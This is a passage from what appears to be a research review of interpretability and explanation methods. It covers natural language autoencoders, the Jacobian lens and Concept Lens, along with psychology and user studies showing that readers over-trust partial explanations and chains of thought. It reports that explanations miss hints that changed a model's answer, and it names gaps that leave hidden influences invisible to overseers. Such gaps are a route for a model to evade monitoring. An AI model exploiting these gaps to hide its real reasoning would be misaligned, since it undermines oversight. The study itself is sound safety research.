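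The proof shows what could happen, and Denamganaï notes that high scores and understandable text might still occur together in the NLAs people actually train. The evidence is mixed. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled them and translated them into French, the FVE fell only slightly, which suggests that their reconstructors relied mainly on ordinary meaning. But Denamganaï cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner warm-started an NLA on deliberately implausible explanations. It reached an FVE of 0.68, almost the same as the 0.70 of a standard NLA, although a judge found about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

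### Two tests of what a reader can learn

Denamganaï's first experiment used public NLAs for two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, and just under 100 real conversations for each. For every conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts of its topic, its genre, and what the user and the assistant did. The same model then made false versions by changing one or two details, such as turning a story about "reality-shifting" into one about time travel. A judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, saw only the NLA's explanation of one activation near the end of the conversation and had to pick the true account from among up to eight false ones. In an easier version, the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations.

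The score is the share of alternatives that rank below the true account, so guessing gives about 0.5. False versions can give themselves away by their wording, so Denamganaï also ran each test with evidence from the wrong conversation. The gain is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the right evidence covers:

gain = (score with right evidence − score with wrong evidence) / (1 − score with wrong evidence)

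The results for Qwen were as follows.

| Evidence | Finding the right conversation | Rejecting altered accounts | Same, with wrong evidence | Gain on altered accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript, read by the judge | 0.970 | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7% |
| NLA explanation, read by the judge | 0.857 | 0.615 | 0.563 | 12.0% |
| Activation, read by a linear probe | 0.857 | 0.658 | 0.586 | 17.3% |

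With the explanation, the judge could usually tell which conversation the activation came from, but it could seldom tell a true account of that conversation from a slightly altered one. Gemma's explanations did better, with a gain of 26%, but this was still far below the gain from the transcript. Denamganaï attributes the pattern to the training procedure, which never requires an explanation to rule out a similar but false account. The explanation only has to help the reconstructor get close to one activation, and a rough description of the topic helps a lot with that.

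A private code between verbalizer and reconstructor doesn't explain the weak results. Denamganaï had each NLA's reconstructor compare the accounts with the other NLA's explanations. Gemma's reconstructor did as well on Qwen's explanations as Qwen's own. Qwen's reconstructor did worse than Gemma's on Gemma's explanations when the true account kept its original wording, so Gemma's verbalizer and reconstructor may share some conventions that other reconstructors miss. But both NLAs failed to separate true accounts from false ones.

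Some of the missing detail may never have reached the verbalizer. The linear probe, a simple classifier that read the activation directly, gained little more than the judge did, and its gain disappeared when Denamganaï reworded the true accounts. One activation near the end of a conversation may hold few of the conversation's details in an accessible form. The transcript's near-perfect result also partly reflects the experiment's design, because the filter for false accounts was a model reading the transcript. The experiment therefore shows how little a reader can learn from one explanation, but not how much of the loss occurred in the translation.

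The second experiment comes closer to isolating the translation and concerns a cause of the model's answer. It adapts the hint experiment from research on chains of thought. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter and no written reasoning. In some prompts, a hint made the model switch to the hinted option. In matched control prompts, the same hint pointed to the option the model chose anyway. The two kinds of transcript look alike because in both, the model gives the letter named in the hint.

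Just before the answer, the activation contained information about which kind of case it was. Given one prompt of each kind from a general-knowledge benchmark, a linear probe ranked them correctly 73% of the time for Qwen and 87% for Gemma. In 465 cases for Qwen and 630 for Gemma, no NLA explanation at that position mentioned a hint. The explanations described the question, its topic and the fact that an answer was due. Nothing that read them gained more than 8%. The explanations didn't even reveal which of four types of hint the prompt contained.

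The chain of thought often omits a hint that changed the answer, and these NLAs would not have revealed it. This result has limits, because Denamganaï read only one explanation per prompt, at a position chosen because the probe worked best there. Explanations taken at the hint itself might well mention it, but that would only show that the model had read the hint, not that the hint changed the answer. Both models are also much smaller than the Claude models in Anthropic's case studies.

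Two other ways of reading the same activations did no better. One was an Activation Oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations. Denamganaï gave it only the request "Describe this text." A direct question about the hint might have produced a more useful answer, but an overseer can only ask about influences they have already thought of.

### The Jacobian lens

The J-lens avoids some of these problems because it uses the model's own machinery to turn an activation into a list of tokens, instead of having a second language model write an explanation.

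A small change to an activation in the middle of a model carries through the later layers and alters the model's final activations, at that position and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of these effects: how much each number at the end changes when one of the earlier numbers changes slightly. The table differs from prompt to prompt, so Anthropic's researchers averaged it over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

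J = average of (change in final activation / change in activation at this layer)

To read an activation h, they multiply it by J and then convert the result into token scores in the same way that the model does at its last layer:

token scores = W × norm(J × h)

Here norm rescales the numbers, and W is the model's own table for converting a final activation into a score for each token. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout. Averaging matters because the aim is to find what an activation makes the model more likely to say across many contexts, not only what it will say next in this one.

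The readout can reveal steps that never appear in the output. In one example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the readout showed "arithmetic" at earlier layers, then "nine" and then "seven" at later ones. At the final layers, it showed the rest of "crookedly".

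The same paper also shows that the lens can miss a concept the model is using, even when that concept has its own token. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked it to continue the passage, it correctly supplied "unacceptable", but no token for "adjective" appeared in the readout. When they asked what part of speech came next, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. Both answers depended on the next word being an adjective, but the lens showed this only when the question asked for the part of speech. A test with the past tense gave a similar result.

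Readers can also wrongly assume that a concept in the readout played a part in the model's answer. Telling the model to ignore a concept made it appear in the readout more often than giving no instruction about it. "Orange" might therefore be in the list only because the model failed to suppress it.

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, to write a public review, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). Nanda was persuaded that models have a kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives useful access to it. Nanda expects the lens to help investigators generate hypotheses, especially ones they hadn't considered. But Nanda doesn't expect it to flag everything important, expects many false positives, and wouldn't be surprised if it were no help in a given case. Nanda thinks almost no existing interpretability method is reliable in all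 these respects.

Nanda also distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithms, and puts the J-lens in the first group. The J-lens can list concepts that are present without showing how the model combined them. In the bakery case, a loan officer given a readout of "rent", "loan" and "refuse" would have to guess whether the rent counted against the bakery or had any effect at all.

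### Does the lens work on other models?

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia reproduced the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using only 25 prompts to compute the averages. Several results were weaker than on Claude, and the experiments on planning in poetry and multi-step arithmetic failed to replicate. Nanda suspects either a mistake in the replication or the limits of a less capable model. In the test of multi-step factual recall, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so the test gave little evidence that the lens had found a separate step.

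In an independent test on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens. The logit lens is a simpler method that applies the model's final conversion directly to a mid-layer activation, without the Jacobian. It was better at recovering the model's next token at all 11 layers of the small version of GPT-2 and at 22 of 23 layers of the medium version. It was also better at predicting tokens further ahead, which the J-lens is supposed to be good at. Using five times as much data to compute the J-lens's averages made almost no difference.

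This failure doesn't undermine the results on Claude, because the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and predicting upcoming text is a different task from finding an intermediate step that the model never writes. A model with 124 million or 355 million parameters may also do little unwritten reasoning for a lens to detect. But the failure shows that researchers shouldn't assume the J-lens works on a new model. Nanda recommends testing it first on problems whose intermediate steps are known and which the model can solve without writing anything down.

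### Concepts longer than one token

The J-lens's most obvious omissions occur because its vocabulary contains only single tokens. Nanda points out that many models split numbers into separate digits, so a model could represent twenty-two as an intermediate result without having a token for it. The same restriction may explain why the lens did poorly in one comparison of methods for detecting reward hacking (a model exploiting its scoring system), because a token such as "reward" could mean many things.

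The concepts the lens can express therefore depend on how a model divides text into tokens. Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens, some of which hold a whole phrase. Nanda, Blank and Bhatia found that tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence" tended to appear in the readout when Qwen processed ambiguous text, such as a line of verse with no context. Steering the model away from these tokens made it less likely to recognise puns and rhymes. Nanda suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies have similar representations that a single-token lens could not express. These results are preliminary, and the researchers chose their examples by hand.

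Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, try to read concepts longer than one token directly. One of their prompts asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", a model would presumably first represent the concept of a black hole. The J-lens lists "black" eighth, but that word could equally begin "black coffee". Their method, Concept Lens, treats such tokens as possible first words and has the model complete them in light of the prompt. It then obtains a representation of each phrase and checks how well that representation matches the original activation.

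A translation with a fuller vocabulary can show differences in a model's activations that don't appear in its answers. In one pair of logic puzzles, one puzzle contradicted itself, but the model answered "Noor is the youngest" to both without mentioning the contradiction. Concept Lens found "youngest person" in the activations for the consistent puzzle and "contradiction between the statements" in those for the other.

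The method still misses a lot. Gong and colleagues tested it on 2,400 fill-in-the-blank prompts with each of five models, and counted a success if the expected concept reached the top ten at any layer in a middle band. The average success rate was 36.6% when the first words came from the J-lens and 54.5% when they came from another token-level method, the R-lens. An existing method that checks a fixed list of concepts had a success rate of 21.7%. Some apparent misses may be correct, since a model could recall "event horizon" without passing through "black hole".

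Most of the failures occurred before the matching step. When Gong and colleagues added the expected concept to the list of candidates, it reached the top ten for 80–99% of prompts, depending on the model and the lens. When the method had to generate the concept itself, the range was 23–62%. They could add the missing concept because the benchmark has a known target for every prompt, but an auditor can't do that when looking for a motive nobody has thought of.

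## Why do people take a partial explanation for a complete one?

Omissions from an explanation do little harm if readers allow for them, but people often don't. Psychologists had evidence of this long before language models existed. People overrate how well they understand mechanisms, give too little weight to unlisted causes, and rarely ask whether they have enough information. These are separate failings, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

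### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday things such as zippers and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study on the same subject, describes their procedure.

1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items.
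3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding of a topic lower after trying to explain it. The drop was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence can't account for all of it.

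Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, list the causes that Rozenblit and Keil proposed, two of which apply directly to partial explanations. People who can name the parts of a system often assume they know how the parts work together. It is also hard to tell when a causal explanation is complete, because it has no obvious end point. In the bakery example, a loan officer who can name the rent and the existing loan may feel that the refusal makes sense without knowing how the model weighed one against the other. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* proposes a similar confusion, in which people asked how a device works instead judge how well they could operate it.

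People tend to rate their understanding of something lower after trying to explain it. Researchers have found this effect in novices, experts and children, and for subjects as different as bicycles, tides and voting, but its cause is less settled. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers and colleagues (2023) report three preregistered studies in which explaining one thing also lowered people's ratings for unrelated things. For instance, after trying to explain a zipper, people said they knew less about how snow forms. Trying to explain a zipper can't show people a specific gap in their knowledge of snow, so part of the drop is probably a general loss of confidence. The first ratings may still have been too high, but the size of the drop is a poor measure of how much someone overestimated their understanding of any one topic.

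These participants also had to explain something from memory, whereas someone who reads a model's reasoning is given an explanation. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* argues that being given an explanation can have the same effect, because people who understand what they can observe of a phenomenon assume that they also understand the mechanism behind it.

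### Causes that nobody lists

In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. They gave college students a fault tree for a car that won't start. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts possible failures into branches. The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused. One group saw six named branches and a seventh called "all other problems". Two other groups each saw only three of the named branches plus the catch-all. The researchers told all the students that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

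Students who accounted for the missing branches would have added those branches' share to "all other problems". The average estimates, in per cent, show that few did.

| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | Starting system, ignition and mischief removed (29) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
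| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| What "all other problems" should have been | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

People who could see the branches removed in the middle column assigned them 39 percentage points. Students who couldn't see them assigned only 6.2 points more to "all other problems", or about 16% of what was missing. For the students in the last column, the figure was about 28%. Both groups assigned the rest to the branches that were still shown. If readers treat a model's explanation in the same way, they will overrate the influences it names as well as overlook the ones it omits.

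A second study by the same team found the same result, and people with a pruned tree also thought starting failures less likely overall. The team then tested professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience. When the tree left out the starting system, ignition and mischief, the mechanics assigned 21.5% to "all other problems". The estimates of mechanics who saw the full tree implied that it should have been 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics allowed for about 41% of the missing share, compared with the students' 16%. But they still missed more than half of it, and the two groups had only 13 and 16 mechanics.

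The researchers attribute the effect to availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. People are less likely to think of examples for a branch that isn't shown. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, a later experiment, again found that people gave too low a figure for "all other", and tested availability against two alternatives. The first, ambiguity about which branch a cause belongs to, made the problem worse in some cases. The second was that readers might expect a credible tree to list all the main causes, which would make a low figure for "all other" reasonable, but this explained none of the effect.

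### Not asking what is missing

The students' pruned trees included a box for whatever had been left out, but most explanations don't. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) tested what happens when nothing on the page suggests that anything is missing.

In one study, 1,261 people in the United States read an article about a school whose water supply was running out and recommended whether it should merge with another school or stay separate. A control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral fact. The others read the neutral fact and the three arguments for only one side.

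People with about half the information rated it just as adequate as the control group rated theirs, with a difference of 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a margin of about 0.02 either way. They also felt equally competent to decide. Yet their recommendations depended largely on which arguments they had read. Merging was favoured by 55% of the control group, about 88% of those who had read only the case for it, and 23% of those who had read only the case against. In an exploratory analysis, the people with less information were more confident in their recommendation, at 71 out of 100 compared with 65 for the control group.

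Gehlbach and colleagues propose that people assume by default that they have enough information and don't consider what they might be missing. They don't seem to do this out of stubbornness. Half of the people who had read one side then read the other, and the team predicted that they would stick to their first view. About two-thirds did, but enough others switched that overall support for merging was close to the control group's. Average confidence fell only from 71 to 67.

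One could object that the result is obvious, since participants had no way of knowing that anyone had withheld arguments from them. Gehlbach and colleagues raise this objection and reply that people usually have no way of knowing what they are missing in real life either. Someone who reads only a model's explanation is certainly in that position. A more serious problem is that their adequacy scale combined the amount of information with its relevance, importance and trustworthiness. A reader could reasonably give four relevant facts a high score without believing they were the only ones.

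Two plainer questions were more informative. Participants' ratings averaged about two-thirds of the way up the scale when they were asked whether they understood enough of the key details, and about halfway when they were asked whether they still had questions. These averages were similar whether people had read half the arguments or all of them. So readers suspected that something was missing, but how strongly they suspected it had little to do with how much was missing. The experiment repeated an earlier one and got similar results, but the same team ran both and used the same school dilemma.

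### From one answer to the whole model

Chromik and colleagues looked for the illusion of explanatory depth in people who had just received an explanation of a machine-learning model. Participants played private lenders and saw the model's estimate of each borrower's risk of default. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees (here, 100), and it used seven facts about each borrower.

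The explanations came from SHAP, a widely used tool that calculates how far each input moved a prediction up or down from an average, here a default risk of 32%. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the risk by 7 percentage points. The average and the contributions of all the inputs add up exactly to the prediction, so the explanation of that one case is arithmetically complete. But it doesn't show how the inputs interact, and the same number of dependents might affect another borrower's risk quite differently.

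Participants saw 16 cases at a time and could draw new ones or test invented borrowers. They then wrote down how they thought the model worked, predicted its output for eight questions, and saw how many they got right. After each stage they rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. Forty people did this on a video call with a moderator, and 107 did it alone online.

| Stage | With a moderator | Alone online |
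|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations raised people's ratings, and learning their test results lowered them again. The online group ended with lower ratings than it gave before seeing any explanation. Writing an account of the model reliably lowered ratings only in the moderated group, which spent much longer on it (10.9 minutes versus 6.7 for the online group). Taking the test didn't lower ratings in either group, so people apparently didn't notice how badly they were doing until they were told their results.

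Both groups did badly on the test. The moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers out of eight and the online group 2.66, when guessing would have given 1.86. These scores are better evidence of over-trust than the fall in people's ratings of their own understanding, since almost anyone who has just failed a test will lower their rating. But the ratings and the scores are on different scales, so we can't subtract one from the other to measure over-trust. A rating of 4 meant that someone thought they knew the relative importance of the inputs, and a person could know that and still fail to place a prediction in the right 20-point band.

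Six participants thought aloud as they worked. All realised that the inputs interacted, but they often misjudged how much. Some formed rules from partial information, such as that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, and missed another input that had also affected those cases. Chromik and colleagues conclude that people understood the explanation of each case but struggled to judge how typical it was.

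### The easier it is to read, the easier to over-read

SHAP can distort a complicated model by oversimplifying it, so the explanations may have caused some of those errors. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) ruled this out by using a logistic regression and a small decision tree, which are simple enough to explain with complete accuracy, so any false conclusion came from the reader.

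In one study, 200 people saw four kinds of explanation: the structure of the model itself, a picture of which inputs lead to which output, a ranking of inputs by importance, and a counterfactual. A counterfactual gives the smallest change that would alter the output. For example, the bakery would have got its loan if its rent had been a tenth lower. This doesn't show that rent was the most important factor, though readers could easily infer that it was. Rent may just have been the easiest factor to change by enough to alter the output.

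For each of the four explanations, participants judged one statement about something it conveyed and one about something outside its scope, and they did better on the first kind. The importance ranking and the picture were the easiest to understand, but they also led more people to conclusions that the explanation didn't support. Within an explanation's scope, people who understood it were more confident than people who didn't. But outside its scope, people who wrongly thought the explanation showed whether the statement was true were more confident than those who saw that it didn't.

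This reversal is the most useful result for anyone who relies on readers to report their own doubts, because the readers who most need correcting are the least likely to ask. The evidence linking ease to over-reading is weaker, because it comes from comparing four kinds of explanation that differ in many other ways, and the statements about them differed too. Xuan and colleagues have since proposed pairing explanations so that each makes up for what the other lacks.

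### Experts and planted errors

Training in machine learning doesn't reliably prevent these mistakes. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Each used either SHAP or a tool for models whose workings can be plotted one input at a time. The researchers built six common problems into the task, most of them faults in the data. For instance, they changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values. The model was then unusually likely to predict a high income for people aged exactly 38.

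The charts showed this spike accurately but didn't show where it came from. Only 4 of the 11 people questioned it. One participant wrote that the explanation "clearly shows it... makes sense" while admitting they had no idea why. Only one person noticed that the data listed federal employees under three different names. On average, participants caught about 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any expression of confusion or suspicion as a catch. Participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

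Here the explanation left out the reason for a pattern, and people either invented one or decided they didn't need one. Some said they trusted the tools for being popular and publicly available. This source of over-trust differs from the ones psychologists describe because it has nothing to do with the content of the explanation.

In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. They had less confidence in the model than people who saw the correct charts, but no less confidence in the explanations. They seem to have noticed that something was wrong and blamed the model. Few people in either group expressed suspicion of the data, the model or the tool, and about two-thirds of all respondents rated the model as ready for use. More experienced people were more sceptical of the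 nonsensical charts. The first study's 11 participants are too few to show how common such errors are, but the survey makes it unlikely that only a few individuals make them.

### Does a fuller explanation help?

If people can't tell how much is missing, the simplest remedy is to leave out less. Of these researchers, only Kulesza and colleagues varied soundness and completeness separately, in their study of a music recommender. To lower soundness, they described a simpler model than the one that had picked the songs, either one decision tree in place of a hundred or a single rule about one feature of the music. To lower completeness, they left out material such as the overview of the process and the figures for how certain the system was.

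Most people given explanations with medium soundness (accuracy) and completeness had some of the lowest scores for understanding. The researchers had expected this level to work best, because a full account might overwhelm people. Three of the four highest scores came from people given the fully accurate and complete version, and only people in that group could correctly describe how the system chose songs. The researchers conclude that completeness matters more than soundness. However, people found the oversimplified version, which had very low soundness, more mentally demanding and lost trust in it.

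The groups were tiny, and the scoring may favour longer explanations. Each person's score was the number of correct statements they made minus the number of incorrect ones, and someone with a longer explanation has more correct statements to repeat. Only the fuller versions had a one-page overview, so their readers may have benefited from that page rather than from completeness in general.

More detail doesn't always help. According to *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, people who received a detailed explanation all at once didn't consistently critique it better than people who received a summary. People who could open the detail step by step took in more without reporting much more effort. People preferred the summaries because they were comfortable to read, but that doesn't show that the summaries contained enough.

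### What carries over to written reasoning?

None of these experiments used a language model's account of its own reasoning. Most explained small models with charts or tables, and Chromik and colleagues are uncertain whether their findings extend to natural language.

The failure to allow for missing information is the finding most likely to apply to explanations of AI reasoning. Gehlbach and colleagues used ordinary prose, the fault trees were lists of causes, and neither experiment involved a model, so the results can't be due to people misreading a chart. A chain of thought that mentions four of ten influences is much like a pruned fault tree without the catch-all branch. However, the students could have remembered that cars have ignition systems, while hardly anyone has a mental list of what might sway a language model. If availability is the cause, readers of a model's reasoning should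 do even worse than the students, but unfamiliarity might also make them warier. These experiments can't establish which effect is stronger.

People probably also generalise too far from a chain of thought, which concerns one answer, just as SHAP's contributions concern one prediction. A chain gives readers less evidence than SHAP does, because it doesn't have to account for the whole answer, while SHAP's contributions must add up to the prediction.

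Fluent prose is about as easy to read as an explanation can be, so the finding that easy explanations invite over-reading suggests that prose should be among the most misleading. This extension is more speculative because over-reading is harder to test in prose. Researchers can write down exactly what an importance ranking covers and then test whether readers go beyond it. A paragraph of reasoning has no such fixed scope, so researchers have to know something that it left out, and with a language model they usually have to plant that information themselves.

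Rozenblit and Keil found that people overrated their grasp of mechanisms far more than their grasp of stories and procedures. A chain of thought reads like a story or a procedure, with one step after another leading to an answer. Readers may judge quite accurately whether they followed the steps, and then feel just as confident that they understand the mechanism that produced the answer. This conjecture would explain why written reasoning is so persuasive, but none of these studies tested it.

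*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that easy access to AI answers will itself make the illusion worse, because people may think they know what they can easily look up, and may mistake a shallow explanation from an authoritative source for a deep one. This is also a prediction, not a measured result. Every participant in these experiments was human, so the results give no direct evidence about AI models that read other models' reasoning. Those models learned from human writing and may have picked up the same habits, but they can also check a text against a long list of possible omissions without getting tired or bored.

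## Do people and AI judges notice what a model's reasoning leaves out?

In experiments, both people and AI judges often misjudge how much they can conclude from a language model's written reasoning. But nearly all of these experiments compare readers who get an explanation with readers who don't, so they measure the effect of an explanation and provide little evidence about whether readers would notice a gap in it. Only one experiment, on AI judges, deleted steps from the reasoning and measured whether the judges scored it lower for completeness.

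The experiments measure up to three outcomes, which don't always change together. Felt understanding is how well readers think they know how the model reached its answer. Trust is how willing they are to accept the answer. Accuracy is how often they are right about either the answer or the reasoning. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) reviews several user studies and concludes that researchers should evaluate readability, preference, correctness and calibrated trust separately.

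### Can readers tell which steps mattered?

To spot a missing step, readers presumably need some idea of which steps matter. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell, using chains of thought that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for 15 grade-school maths problems. They split each chain into sentences and worked out which earlier sentences a later one depended on.

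1. Choose a target sentence and delete one earlier sentence, keeping all the others.
2. Have the model write the target sentence again, with random variation switched off.
3. Have another model rate the similarity of the old and new sentences from 0 to 10. A rating of 2 or less means that the target depended on the deleted sentence, and 8 or more means that it didn't.

Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question marked four earlier sentences, and the target depended on exactly one of them. As a hint, people saw how the target would begin without that sentence.

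Participants chose correctly 29.0% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Nobody scored above 48%. A science background didn't help, nor did spending longer on a question, and people who expected to do well did no better than the rest. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time. Scores averaged 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's chains and 20.9% on Qwen's, which is below the 25% expected from guessing.

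One of the questions suggests why the task is so hard. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The target depended on the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." An earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint seems the natural choice, but deleting it made no difference because the model could still read the length in the problem.

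This example also shows a limit of the test, which identifies what the next sentence depended on, not what the answer depended on. The model would probably have found the right total either way. Someone who chose the length of the sprint understood the solution but not how the text steered the model. The 29% is therefore good evidence against treating a chain as a record of how the model computed its answer, but weaker evidence that people misjudge which facts decided the answer. Levy and colleagues didn't measure trust or test whether people notice omissions. Still, readers who can't tell which visible sentences mattered are likely to have trouble noticing that an important one is missing.

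### What happens when people see the reasoning

The largest of the user studies, *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), gave 559 people an AI assistant to help them answer ten logic questions in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test. One group saw only the assistant's answers. Another saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer. A third saw the full chain of thought and then had to press a button to see the answer.

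The researchers chose questions on which the assistant got exactly five of the ten right, and didn't tell people which five. Afterwards, people estimated their own scores. The researchers had promised them a small bonus if their estimate matched their real score.

| Average result | Answer only | Summary and answer | Full chain, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
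| Estimated own score out of 10 | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Actual score out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |

Summaries raised trust without making people more accurate. People who saw the full reasoning chain also trusted the AI more than the answer-only group did, but they scored lower and didn't realise it. Over-trust was 17 percentage points with the answer alone and 24 with the full chain, so hiding the chain would have left most of the over-trust in place.

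The full-chain group's lower scores may come from a difference between models rather than from the chain itself. The other two groups used GPT-5, but only summaries of its reasoning are available, so the full-chain group used gpt-oss-20b. Fernandes and colleagues made sure both models got the same number of questions right, but one may have written more clearly than the other. The comparison between summaries and answers alone avoids this problem because both groups used GPT-5.

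In their comments, people described how they used the reasoning. About 35% of the full-chain group mostly let the model answer for them, compared with 28% of the summary group. Some worked out their own answer first and then compared it with the model's reasoning (21% with the full chain and 29% with the summary). One person in the full-chain group wrote that the model "guided me step by step". About a tenth of that group found the chain too long or confusing, and some asked the assistant to shorten it. Missing information was not a main theme in the comments, but participants had not been asked about it.

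Self-reports were a poor guide to who was being careful. People who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their own thinking when working with AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others (correlation of 0.18).

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people how well they understood the way the model had reached its answers, which Fernandes and colleagues didn't do. In the study, 125 high-school graduates judged answers to maths, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The questions were meant to be too hard for participants to check the answers themselves. Each person judged eight answers, half of which were wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The last column of the table gives the share of responses that called the text helpful for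 understanding how the AI had reached its answer.

| Text shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct | Called helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the chain | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
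| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

The ratings in the last column are the most surprising result. People found DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning chains less helpful for understanding how it reached its answers than arguments that a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote afterwards. Those arguments had no connection to how R1 reached its answers. Each person saw only one kind of text, so nobody could compare them. People's sense of understanding seems to have depended on how well the text explained the answer, regardless of whether it reflected the model's reasoning.

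In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the reasoning chain accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones; they accepted 54% of wrong answers with or without it. This is weaker support than the paper's conclusion needs, which is that chains make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are correct. One-sided arguments did raise acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of a few percentage points could easily be due to chance. The same caution applies to the most encouraging result, that people who read arguments for and against accepted fewer wrong answers.

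People's feeling of understanding was more closely linked to their trust in the answers than to how accurately they judged them. When people called the reasoning chain helpful, they accepted 87% of answers and judged 56% correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Palod and colleagues warn against concluding that bad explanations improve judgment. Most of the answers that came with chains rated unhelpful were wrong, so people who distrusted them were usually right. This suggests that a hard-to-follow chain can be a sign of a wrong answer.

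### When an explanation does improve accuracy

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the AI's answer. Twenty-seven people solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern. They gave their own answer, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could revise their answer after each.

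| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, and the explanation did not improve their accuracy further. Only the explanation made them more confident. That rise was small, and some of it could have come from looking at the puzzle again, since nobody got a third look without an explanation. The figures also combine written explanations with heat maps of the image.

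In a second experiment with similar puzzles, 100 people worked alone or with one of four kinds of help, and the AI was wrong on four puzzles out of ten. People who read a written explanation corrected 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, while those who saw the probability the AI gave each option corrected 37.5%. But the differences between the groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055), and overall accuracy was similar with every kind of help.

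A third experiment, with 80 people and LSAT questions, had a very different result. Here the explanations came from ChatGPT-5, and the AI was again right on 60% of questions.

| Help given | AI's right answers accepted | AI's wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
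| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

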